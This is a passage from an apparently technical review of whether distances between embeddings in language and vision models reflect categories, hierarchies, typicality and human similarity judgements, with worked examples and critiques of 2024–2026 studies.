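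$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. An entry is 0 if two words meet only as often as chance predicts. Word2vec's vectors can be approximated from the leading eigenvectors of this table, each of which supplies one coordinate for every word.

They assume that each matrix entry depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet, and that it stays positive and falls as the steps increase. For a symmetric tree in which every category has two subcategories, they prove that the eigenvectors separate the branches in order from coarse to fine. In their example, "organism" divides into "animal" and "plant", "animal" into "bird" and "fish", and "plant" into "flower" and "tree". The first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second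 is positive for one kingdom and negative for the other, and the next two separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree". With their fitted exponential curve, the first four eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80, out of a total of 13.77.

Several of Park's right angles follow directly from the assumption. "Bird" and "fish" are each one step from "animal", so they have the same dot product with it. "Animal" is therefore at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "fish". For a similar reason, the difference between "animal" and "plant" is also at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "fish".

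A parent's vector need not be at a right angle to the step from parent to child. On the fitted curve, "animal" has a dot product of 1.97 with itself but only 0.57 with "bird", so the cosine between "animal" and the step to "bird" is −0.60. Park's theorem is about vectors fitted to all of a category's words, and it needn't hold for the vector of the category's name.

Step counts are also the same in both directions, so nothing in the assumption marks "animal" as the category and "bird" as the member. "Organism" stands out only because it is in the middle of the tree. Redrawing the same tree with "bird" at the top would not change the table.

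Nava and Wyart report that the predicted pattern appears in word2vec for many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, and in Gemma-2B's output vectors. These are favourable cases because they chose words with a single sense among the candidates, gave each word one parent and sampled only perfectly symmetric trees. Word2vec was never trained to keep "animal" separate from "bird", so the result weakens the argument that such geometry reveals a special mechanism in language models, though it doesn't rule one out.

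### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines concepts by their attributes, which makes "is a kind of" a one-way relation. Each attribute, such as having feathers, has a direction and a threshold. A concept has the attribute if its vector's dot product with the direction reaches the threshold. The vectors that reach the threshold form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes occupies the overlap of their half-spaces, and adding an attribute can shrink the overlap but cannot enlarge it. If eagles have all the attributes of birds and also hunt, the region for "eagle" therefore lies inside the region for "bird".

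These concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, which means that any two have a most specific concept that includes both and a most general concept that both include. Xiong proves this, but the proof works for any table that records which objects have which attributes, so random directions would also produce a lattice. Evidence that the vectors encode "is a kind of" has to come from how well the inclusions match a reference.

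To compare concepts in practice, Xiong replaces the hard boundaries with a score. Let $\pi_A$ be the list of concept $A$'s dot products with the attribute directions, scaled to length 1. The degree to which $A$ is a kind of $B$ is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A\sqsubseteq B)=\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))},$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\phi(x)=\log(1+e^x)$. The score is high if $A$ has the attributes that are prominent in $B$, and it changes when $A$ and $B$ trade places.

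The difference can be small and can point the wrong way. In an invented example with four attributes (feathers, laying eggs, flying and swimming), "bird" is positive on the first two and neutral on the others. "Puffin" is equally positive on all four, and "penguin" matches "puffin" except that it is negative on flying.

| Member | Member as a kind of bird | Bird as a kind of the member |
|---|---|---|
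| puffin | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| penguin | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The score is correct for the puffin, but it wrongly implies that a bird is a kind of penguin, because it penalises the penguin for being unable to fly even though "bird" doesn't specify whether the animal can fly.

Xiong tested the account on animals, plants, food, events and cognition in WordNet, using GPT-4o to choose the attributes and decide which concepts have them. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. Fitted directions recovered the attributes with scores of about 78 to 83 in the three physical domains and 70 to 75 for events and cognition. A baseline that used class averages scored between 50 and 68, and random directions scored 45 to 50.

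For the "is a kind of" relation itself, the fitted directions scored 77.1 on animals with Llama 3.1, compared with 66.7 for averages and 47.3 for random directions. Xiong writes that the fitted directions did better than averages in every domain, but in the table the averages scored higher for plants in Mistral-7B (60.5, compared with 57.1).

The method can also search for concepts that fall under both of two others. For "dog" and "wolf", the top results are "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", with "beagle" and "retriever" further down. None of these is a kind of wolf, and the list looks much like the nearest neighbours of "dog".

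### Trees built from cosines

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues rely on distance throughout *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026). They studied 13 models, including several versions of CLIP, that place pictures and texts in the same space. For each class in a set of labelled pictures, they averaged the embeddings of its pictures, its text descriptions or both. They then repeatedly merged the two classes or groups with the highest cosine similarity, and gave each new group the average of the two vectors, rescaled to length 1. They named each group after the nearest WordNet concept not yet used.

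This procedure returns a tree for any vectors, including random ones. It places each parent among its children by design, and the order of merging determines which concept is the parent. The names given to parents can be odd. One model's tree, built only from pictures, grouped "bird" with "deer" under "avifaunal", which means relating to birds.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether a tree reflects how the model sorts pictures. They classified new pictures by starting at the top of the tree and moving to the nearer child at each step, then compared the accuracy with that of choosing the nearest class directly. The tree's accuracy was on average 94% of the direct accuracy on a set with 10 classes, but 26% on ImageNet, with up to 1,000 classes.

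A small example shows how a tree of averages goes wrong. If four classes lie on a line at 0, 4, 9 and 10, the method merges 9 with 10 and 0 with 4, which gives parents at 9.5 and 2. A picture at 6 is nearest to the class at 4, but it is nearer to the parent at 9.5 than to the one at 2, so the first step takes it into the wrong branch. Deeper trees have more steps where this mistake can happen.

Classification was more accurate with pictures (74%) than with texts (52%), but the trees from texts matched human taxonomies slightly better. Their matching score was 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.032 for the difference. More accurate encoders also tended to have trees less like the human taxonomies, with a correlation of about −0.45 for one reference taxonomy and weaker correlations for two others.

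The matching score is fairly lenient towards bad groupings. It represents each group by the most specific reference category that covers all the group's classes. A parent group contains all the classes of its child group, so if the reference is a tree, the parent's category always includes the child's. A bad grouping therefore loses points only by making the jumps between levels longer.

### Relations without a shared direction

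If a single direction encoded "is a kind of", the step from "bird" to "robin" would run parallel to the step from "furniture" to "chair". *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to insist on a single direction, although it covers analogies rather than category membership.

One study compared words for water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees. For each concept, it took the average hidden state in texts that express the concept and subtracted the average in texts that don't. It arranged 18 water words on three scales from cold to hot and calculated the step from each colder word to each warmer one on the same scale. Each of these 49 steps had a counterpart between two temperatures in degrees. The study then calculated the cosine distance between every two steps within each domain, which gave one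 table of distances for water and one for temperatures.

In a middle layer of a small Gemma model, the tables for the two domains had a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the labels gave an average of 0.31, and at most one shuffle in 5,000 did as well as the real pairing. But the average cosine between a step from one water word to another and the matching step in degrees was 0.07. The two domains therefore have similar internal arrangements, but their matching steps point in nearly unrelated directions. Two curves that each run from cold to hot and bend in the same way would be enough to produce this.

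The method also found matching arrangements for three metaphors, such as argument and war, and two larger models gave similar results. The match between ideas and food was no longer significant at the same layer after the researchers removed one pair whose vector worked poorly. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance. The vectors for individual temperatures were also poor at making the model write about those temperatures, so they may not represent the concepts well. Cowley and colleagues also say they haven't shown that the model uses any of these arrangements.

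If "is a kind of" is encoded in a similar way, the vectors from categories to their members could form matching patterns without being parallel. Failing to find a common direction then wouldn't show that the relation is missing.

### What this means for a name near its members

The four accounts of categories read membership from different measurements:

| Account | What membership depends on | What separates category from member |
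|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Projection onto the category's vector | The member's vector contains the category's |
| Xiong | Projections onto attribute directions | The category requires fewer attributes |
| Nava and Wyart | Dot products that fall with steps in a tree | Only the position in the tree |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | Cosine between averages | The order in which the method merges groups |

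Projection and distance can give very different results. In Gemma-2B's whitened output table, the average squared length of a token's vector is 2,048, or 1 per dimension. Suppose that "robin" and "penguin" each have a value of 5 along the direction for birds and have nothing else in common. Other tokens' values along that direction have a spread of about 1. If those values followed a normal curve, fewer than one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would reach 5 by chance, so projection would identify both words as birds almost without error.

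But for vectors of average length, each of the two words has a cosine of only $5/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.11$ with the direction for birds. Their cosine with each other is $25/2048\approx0.012$, which is less than the 0.022 that is typical of two random vectors. Neither word would appear among the other's nearest neighbours. (Real birds have more in common than this, so their cosines should be higher.)

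Members of a category can therefore be far from each other and from the category's vector, while a projection still identifies them all as members. The word "bird" needn't be close to any of them, because the direction comes from the member words and "bird" has its own vector. If "bird" is close to them, this may be only because it occurs in the same texts, which would also bring "nest" close.

To test whether a model encodes a doubtful case such as "penguin" as a kind of bird, researchers can fit a direction to other birds and see whether the projection of "penguin" onto it falls among those of held-out birds or those of other animals. This is a better test than measuring the distance between "penguin" and "bird", but unlike a list of nearest neighbours, it requires researchers to decide beforehand which words are birds.

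## Agreement between model distances and human categories

The categories so far, such as which words are birds, have come from WordNet or the researcher. A model's distances can also be compared with people's judgments of how alike two things are. Studies that do this usually use representational similarity analysis.

### Representational similarity analysis on four items

Take "robin", "penguin", "hammer" and "saw", which form six pairs. People rate how different the two things in each pair are, from 0 to 10, and the researcher computes the cosine distance between the model's vectors for each pair. Both sets of numbers are then replaced by their ranks, with 1 for the closest pair (invented numbers):

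| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer, saw | 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| robin, penguin | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| penguin, saw | 7 | 3 | 0.61 | 4 |
| penguin, hammer | 8 | 4 | 0.63 | 6 |
| robin, hammer | 9 | 5 | 0.60 | 3 |
| robin, saw | 10 | 6 | 0.62 | 5 |

The score is Spearman's rank correlation. With $N$ pairs and a difference of $d$ between the two ranks of a pair, it is

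$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)} .$$

The squared differences here are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 12, so $\rho=1-72/210\approx0.66$.

Only the order of the pairs counts, so, as with the earlier ordinal tests, angles and cosine distances give the same score, and the missing zero point of a rating scale does no harm. The two systems also don't need matching coordinates, and the human side doesn't need vectors at all. (A reparametrisation can still change the score, because it can change which distances are longer.)

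Ranking the distances discards the sizes of the gaps between them. The model's distances between animals and tools all lie between 0.60 and 0.63, a spread that may be little more than noise, yet disagreements about their order account for 10 of the 12 points in the sum. The large gap between 0.35 and 0.60 counts as a single step. The table also has only one number per pair, so it omits any difference between the two directions of a comparison.

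The six pairs aren't independent, since moving "robin" changes three of them. To test whether a score could be due to chance, researchers usually shuffle the item labels in one table many times, recomputing the correlation each time. Four items have only 24 orderings, so even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 1/24.

### High scores from coarse groups

Adding "sparrow" and "chisel" makes three birds and three tools. Of the 15 pairs, six are within a category and nine are across categories. Suppose people and the model agree only that every pair within a category is closer than every pair across categories.

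| Order of the other distances in the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Within categories reversed, across categories correct | 0.88 |
| Random in both | 0.72 on average |
| Reversed in both | 0.45 |

Within each category, the distances in the top row's model exactly reverse the human order of similarity. If people judge "robin" and "sparrow" to be the most similar pair of birds, this model places them furthest apart of any two birds, but it still scores 0.88.

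For large tables there is a simple formula for the middle row. If a share $p$ of the pairs is within categories, putting those pairs in random order lowers the expected correlation by $p^3$, and doing the same to the other pairs lowers it by $(1-p)^3$. That leaves

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3=3p(1-p),$$

which reaches 0.75 when half the pairs are within categories. A researcher who sees a correlation of 0.7 therefore can't tell whether the model has any fine structure without also computing the correlation inside each category.

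Zhu and colleagues studied 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other subjects, such as jokes and legal advice. The expert table of symptom overlaps lists no symptoms for those 11. A much cruder table, which records only whether two communities belong to the same group (mental health or other), has a correlation of 0.71 with the expert table.

The smaller of the two text encoders, with 0.6 billion parameters and no extra training, scored 0.703 over all 28 communities, which is no better than a table that contains no symptoms. The result within the 17 mental-health communities, which Zhu and colleagues treat as their main one, is better evidence. There the same encoder scored 0.541, and the other, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.628. Training the encoders to recognise which community a post came from raised these scores to 0.712 and 0.763, even though the training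 labels contained no symptoms.

Shared topics explain part of the agreement. When Zhu and colleagues controlled for the topics each community discusses, the smaller encoder's score fell from about 0.70 to 0.42. That check seems to cover all 28 communities, so the remaining 0.42 may still partly reflect the coarse division. The expert table is a reference for communities, not a scheme for diagnosing people.

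### Category boundaries and typical members

People strongly agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example something is of its category. Eleanor Rosch collected typicality ratings in the 1970s, as did Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, put three of these old data sets into machine-readable form and compared them with more than 40 language models. Rosch's 1973 set has 48 items, her 1975 set has 552, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 set has 449. Together they cover 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. The models have up to 72 billion parameters, and all are open because the method needs access to their vectors.

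To test category boundaries, Shani and colleagues grouped the items' vectors without using the category names. They used k-means, which forms groups whose members lie close to the group's mean, and set the number of groups to the number of human categories. They measured the match between the two groupings with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The average was about 0.45 for input-table vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of much larger models.

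The average of 0.45 is hard to reconcile with an appendix table of the input-table results, which gives BERT-large between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three data sets and most other models less than 0.15. The finding that the groups match human categories better than chance is easier to believe than the exact level of agreement.

Typicality was a separate test, and this one depended on the category name. Shani and colleagues took the cosine similarity between "robin" and "bird", did the same for every other member, and correlated the results with the human ratings. If people and models agreed, the best examples would lie closest to the name. On Rosch's 1975 data, the input-table correlations were:

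| Model | Correlation with typicality |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.35 |
| GloVe | 0.33 |
| CLIP's text encoder (larger-patch version) | 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.03 |

A model's vectors can fall into roughly the right groups even when their distance to the category name is only weakly related to how typical each member is. This is a problem for using closeness to "bird" to measure how much of a bird something is.

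The weak correlations may partly come from how the test combines categories. The results marked as significant are consistent with each correlation covering all 552 items in the data set at once. Suppose that typical, middling and atypical birds have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with "bird", and that the corresponding pieces of furniture have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with "furniture". The cosines order each category perfectly by typicality, but the combined rank correlation is only 0.48, because every piece of furniture is further from "furniture" than any bird is from "bird". Combining categories can therefore hide fine structure as well as create a false appearance of it. Computing the correlation separately for each category would show whether combining them weakened the results.

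It's not entirely clear which point Shani and colleagues measured distance to. The text describes the vector for the category name, but the table captions describe the mean of the members' vectors, which can be a different point. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. On that scale, agreement should produce negative correlations, so either the captions are wrong or someone reversed the scale before calculating the correlations.

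### Input-table vectors and hidden layers

Early versions of the study used only vectors from the input table. Many entries in that table are fragments of words, which later layers must combine, so weak typicality there might show only that the researchers had measured the wrong layer.

In the latest version of their paper, Shani and colleagues include every hidden layer. They put each item into the sentence "This is a ...", averaged the vectors of the item's tokens, and found the layer where the groups of vectors best matched human categories. They then put the category name into the same sentence and repeated the typicality test at that layer.

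Typicality scores improved little, if at all. BERT-large fell from 0.28 to 0.15 on the 1975 data, and the CLIP text encoder fell from 0.32 to 0.06. The tables show a more mixed pattern than the systematic decline Shani and colleagues describe. Of the 30 models with both figures for the 1975 data, excluding word2vec and GloVe, scores fell for 15, rose for 13 and stayed the same for 2. Almost all the scores were low in both places.

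This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The layer that best separates birds from furniture may not be the one that best ranks birds by typicality, and the study doesn't report typicality for any other hidden layer.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure gives better scores to groups whose members lie close to the group's mean in the model's space. K-means searches for such groups, and nobody chose the human categories that way, so the k-means groups would have an advantage in almost any space. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how people compress concepts.

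### When an untrained network also agrees

In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) asked whether image distances predict how people use a new word. The data come from 12 online experiments that Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran with 520 adults. Each adult saw a made-up word with one or three example pictures, such as three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds or three different animals. They then chose which of 24 pictures the word could also name.

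Vera used eight trained image encoders to measure the cosine distance from each test picture to the mean of the examples. The analysis covered the eight test pictures from the same broad domain as the examples, and it controlled for how closely each picture was related to the examples and which kind of examples the person had seen. With all eight encoders, people were less likely to extend the word to more distant pictures. In DINOv2-small, Vera's reference encoder, the odds of choosing a picture fell by a factor of about 24 for each standard deviation increase in distance.

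That looks like good evidence that these encoders have learned something about how people group things. But Vera ran the same analysis on a network with random weights that had never seen a picture:

| Source of the distances | Change in log-odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | −4.30 |
| DINOv2-small | −3.16 |
| Untrained network | −1.10 |
| CVCL, trained on one child's head-camera videos | −0.62 |
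| Masked autoencoder | −0.20 |
| Raw pixels | 0.12 |

For the untrained network, the odds fell by a factor of about 3, a stronger association than two of the trained encoders showed. The association presumably arises because a random network still gives similar outputs for pictures with similar shapes and textures, and things that share a name often look alike. Raw pixels don't show the association, so the network's design must contribute something, but Vera didn't test what.

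Without this control, a researcher could have credited the masked autoencoder's slope to visual concepts that it had learned. With it, that slope is no evidence of learning at all, and for the stronger encoders only the excess over −1.10 is. (Even the excess is approximate, because each slope uses the standard deviation of its own encoder's distances.)

The result also became less certain when Vera let the effect of distance vary between pictures. Seven of the eight trained encoders still had a negative average slope, but only five had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and DINOv2-small was not one of them. The untrained network's slope was still clearly negative.

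The same control exposes a weakness of significance tests in representational similarity analysis. Vera compared distances between categories with three sets of human data, two on similarity and one on how often people confuse categories. All eight trained encoders had significant positive correlations with all three sets, but so did the untrained network. It scored 0.11 on both similarity sets and 0.53 on the confusion data, where the masked autoencoder scored 0.44. The other trained encoders did agree better with the similarity data than the untrained network, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70. A test of whether the correlations exceed zero would miss this difference, because every network passes it.

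Studies of text also need an untrained encoder as a control, as the test for "bird" does, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one among their four controls. Shani and colleagues come closer, because they tracked the language model OLMo through its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero after 1,000 steps to about 0.45 after 100,000, so in that model the agreement comes from training.

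### A model's choices and its own hidden states

How high these correlations should be depends partly on how well people's answers reflect their concepts, and behaviour is an indirect measure of anyone's concepts. With a language model, unlike a person, a researcher can collect answers and also examine the internal representations.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested eight models on 5,000 English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and chose the two most related to the cue. Each cue had 313 rounds, so that each of the other nouns appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model responded to each cue 126 times, writing five words each time. No people took part, so the study compares each model with itself.

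Two cues counted as similar if the model gave similar answers to both, after a correction for answers that are common everywhere. Schiekiera and colleagues then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the model's hidden states, and did the same for some other references:

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
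| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of static embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which use the sizes of the similarities and not just their order, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores of Zhu and colleagues. A model's own choices correlated with its own distances at only 0.43, and the other models' hidden states predicted those distances much better. A moderate correlation between people's choices and a model's distances therefore doesn't show that people and the model have different concepts, because some of the gap may come from the task.

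The choice of task made a large difference. Forced choice tests every cue against the same set of candidates, but free associations are scattered over a huge vocabulary, so two related cues may share few answers. The correlation with forced choice also depended on how the vectors were obtained. It was 0.35 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over 50 natural sentences, and 0.46 when the word appeared in the task's own instructions.

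Agreement was also modest for nearest neighbours, which researchers look at most often. On average, about one of a word's five nearest neighbours by hidden state was also among its five nearest by forced choice. That is far more than the roughly one in a thousand expected by chance.

### Apple, orange and android

Ask people which is the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android". Those who think of fruit will choose "android", and those who think of phones will choose "orange". (Customers of the French phone company Orange may have trouble choosing at all.)

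If 70% of people asked about "apple" think of the fruit and the rest think of the company, "apple" and "orange" get a similarity of 0.7, while "apple" and "android" get 0.3. If the same question appeared in the middle of a survey about phones, the two scores might be reversed, even though nobody's concepts had changed. The scores depend on the context people assume, as we would expect from Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia.

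Large data sets of similarity judgements compare the same pair of items in many contexts. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object. Each judgement involves three items, and the third helps to set the context for the other two. "Apple" and "orange" go together if the third item is "hammer", but perhaps not if it is "pear". Averaging over third items gives one similarity figure per pair, and that figure depends on which other objects are on the list.

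Studdiford and colleagues avoided one mismatch by giving 77 language models, like people, three items at a time and asking which of two was more similar to the third. They then used the answers to build a vector for each concept, as other researchers had done for people. Models trained to follow instructions agreed better with people than models without that training. But this method compares models' answers with people's answers, and the study of forced choice suggests that a model's answers can be a fairly imprecise guide to its hidden states.

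The Lewis and Frank experiments with new words show that context can strongly affect how people categorise even pictures. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, adults extended the word to 1.1% of the pictures that shared only the broad category, such as other animals. After three examples from across the broad category, they extended it to 77.5%. In DINOv2-small, the average distance from those pictures to the mean of the examples hardly differed, at 0.892 and 0.845. Adults inferred from the examples how broad the word was meant to be, and the distances reflected little of that inference.

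Some scores rate an embedding, or a feature inside a model, as interpretable when it agrees with human similarity judgements. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on which meaning of a word the raters had in mind. Suppose one model places "apple" and "orange" closest together, "apple" and "android" next, and "orange" and "android" furthest apart. Its distances have a rank correlation of 1 with the judgements of people who think of fruit, but only 0.5 with those of people who think of phones. A second model that swaps the first two pairs gets the reverse scores.

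Averaging the ratings doesn't resolve this disagreement. If half the raters judge "apple" to be more similar to "orange" and half to "android", the two come out equally similar to it on average. The model that best matches the averages then places both at the same distance from "apple", although no rater held that view. A static embedding can hardly do better than this compromise, because it has only one vector for "apple".

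Contextual embeddings allow a fairer comparison. A researcher can show people "apple" in a sentence about phones, take the model's vector from the same sentence, and report the score for each context separately. Typicality ratings also need matched contexts, because Rosch's participants rated an orange as a fruit, whereas the template "This is a ..." doesn't indicate whether "orange" means the fruit or the colour. By Shani and colleagues' own count, the median word has two senses in WordNet, though they argue that ambiguity is too rare in their data to matter.

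An easily understood feature can also get a low score. One that responds to "apple" and "android" but not to "orange" would look incoherent to raters who think of fruit, but it would be obvious to anyone who had heard the word "phone". High agreement among the raters doesn't rule this out, because raters who all think of fruit will agree almost perfectly and still give the feature a low score.

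## Whether a model's behaviour follows its distances

The distances between a model's hidden states could agree perfectly with human judgements and still have no effect on what the model does, because later layers may magnify some differences between those states and remove others.

In the toy example, each animal has one number for being a bird and one for flying. If the first number is made much larger for birds, "robin" becomes (9, 1), "penguin" (8, −1) and "bat" (1, 1). By Euclidean distance, "robin" is then 2.2 from "penguin" and 8 from "bat". If a later layer uses only the second number to answer "Can it fly?", the model gives "robin" the same answer as "bat" and the opposite answer to "penguin", its nearest neighbour. If the layer uses the first number to answer a question about feathers, "robin" gets the same answer as "penguin". Behaviour can therefore follow distance on one question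 and not on another, so anyone who claims that it follows distance has to specify the behaviour.

Distance does give one general guarantee. Let $F(h)$ be the output when the hidden state is $h$ and everything else in the prompt stays the same. If moving the hidden state by one unit changes the output by at most $K$, then

$$\|F(h)-F(h')\|\le K\,\|h-h'\| .$$

Vectors that are close enough must therefore produce similar outputs. But $K$ can be large, in which case there may be no two real words whose vectors are close enough. The bound also allows distant vectors to produce identical outputs.

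### Changing a hidden state to see what depends on it

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that a researcher may be able to recover a quantity, such as the position of a robot's gripper, from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it.

To test whether a model uses a difference between embeddings, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, changes part of a hidden state, then runs the remaining layers and checks the output. In the example above, changing the first number of "robin" from 9 to 1 moves it 8 units, exactly onto "bat", but doesn't change the answer about flying. Changing the second number from 1 to −1 moves it only 2 units and reverses the answer. The first number separates "robin" from "bat", but the model doesn't use it for this question.

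An arbitrary change can produce a hidden state that never occurs naturally, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. Researchers therefore often copy values from the model's run on a second prompt instead of inventing them.

### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used such an intervention on category names and their members. They told a model that dogs are "daxable", a made-up property, and asked whether corgis are too. A model that relies on category membership should answer yes for every kind of dog. But in Sloman's experiments, published in 1998, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

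The test used 44 categories and 1,281 kinds of object. It paired each category with its members and with an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category, and half were those least similar.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. The first was the cosine between word-sense vectors made from ALBERT, an older language model. The second used vectors called SPoSE, which other researchers had fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. SPoSE had no vectors for category names, so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members. With these averages, "bee" was closer to "bird" (cosine 0.92) than "penguin" was (0.82), and "eagle" was the closest of the three (0.95).

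Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave answers that matched category membership for 84% to 90% of the pairs chosen by word sense, and for 79% to 85% of those chosen with SPoSE. Chance is 50%, but a model could do much better using similarity alone. For example, a category with 20 members has 10 similar non-members and 10 dissimilar ones. If every member is more similar to the category than the dissimilar non-members are, a model could answer yes to everything except those 10 and be correct for 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%, without any knowledge of categories.

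The similar non-members, such as "bee" for "bird", are therefore the most informative cases. Under the rule, the answer for them is always yes, but the models' average probability of yes was usually below one half, with the exception of Llama 3 on the SPoSE pairs. For members, the average was mostly above one half even when similarity was low. Category membership thus affects the answers in a way that these similarities don't explain.

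Similarity matters too, but the correlations that Rodriguez and colleagues report overstate the evidence for this. The models' probability of answering yes had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with word-sense similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 with SPoSE similarity. If members and similar non-members were equally close to the category name, a model that used membership alone would show a correlation of about 0.4, because the dissimilar items are all non-members. Comparing members with each other, and non-members with each other, gives better evidence. In both groups, the models were on average more likely to say yes to the more similar items.

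Rodriguez and colleagues used similarity as measured by ALBERT and by people, rather than the tested models' own distances, because those distances would have required a separate set of non-members for each model. Their results show that the models' answers depend partly on these similarities, but the models' own vectors may arrange the same items differently.

### Swapping the answer to "is B a kind of A?"

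For the intervention, Rodriguez and colleagues assumed that the model first works out whether the second noun is a kind of the first, then uses the result to answer. If so, some part of a hidden state should hold that result. One prompt might ask about birds and orchids, where the answer is no, and another about birds and robins, where it is yes. Copying that part of the hidden state from the second prompt into the first should make the model say that orchids are daxable.

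The part of the hidden state to copy needn't line up with individual coordinates, so distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the state and a set of rotated coordinates to copy. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on 3,000 pairs and counted how often copying those coordinates produced the expected answer on other pairs.

Copying worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. It worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, because the model hasn't yet processed the second. As a control, the method was also trained to make the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The scores were always lower, so the method can't produce just any result.

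They then tested the copied part on hard pairs only, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members. For the SPoSE pairs, the best results were:

| Model | Model's own answers, all pairs | After copying, all pairs | After copying, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 80% | 63% |
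| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The drop was smaller with word-sense similarity, from 86–90% to 81–85%. When they trained the method only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that either membership or similarity could explain the results, the part it found relied more on similarity.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are fundamentally entangled in these models. The drop shows that similarity affects the copied part, since a pure record of membership would do equally well on hard pairs. But "entangled" suggests that the two can't be separated, which the experiment doesn't test. After copying, accuracy on all pairs is almost the same as the models' own, so the copied part may just carry over the mistakes the models already make about bees and penguins.

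This is good evidence that the models use something like "B is a kind of A" when they answer, but it isn't evidence that they use the distance between the two nouns' vectors, because the intervention copied a result and never moved one vector towards the other. A direct test would move the vector for "penguin" towards the one for "bird" in small steps, keep the rest of the prompt fixed and record the probability that the model answers "yes". It would also move "penguin" equally far in other directions, to check whether any change of that size has the same effect.

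### When values lie along a curve

Dates, colours and ages have intermediate values, unlike types of bird. A model can represent these values as points along a curve, and the distance between two points can then be measured either in a straight line or along the curve.

On a perfect circle, measuring distance straight across rather than along the curve makes little difference to the order. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, January is 0.52 from February by either measure, while July is 2 away straight across and 3.14 along the circle. The distances differ, but the nearest and furthest months are the same. On a horseshoe, the order changes as well. If a curve follows 330° of that circle, its two ends are 0.52 apart straight across and 5.76 apart along the curve, so the straight-line distance makes the first and last values look like neighbours.

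Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when the distance along such a curve matches the distance between the values themselves. ("Manifold" is the general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.) They assume first that values and unit vectors correspond one to one, without jumps. Their second assumption is that for values $z$ and $z'$ close together, the cosine depends only on the distance $d$ between them:

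$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z'))=g\bigl(d(z,z')^2\bigr),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the vector for $z$ and $g$ is a smooth function that falls as the distance starts to grow from zero. The assumption leaves cosines between distant values free.

Their theorem then says that every path through the values has a matching path through the vectors, and that its length is

$$L_{\text{vectors}}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L_{\text{values}} .$$

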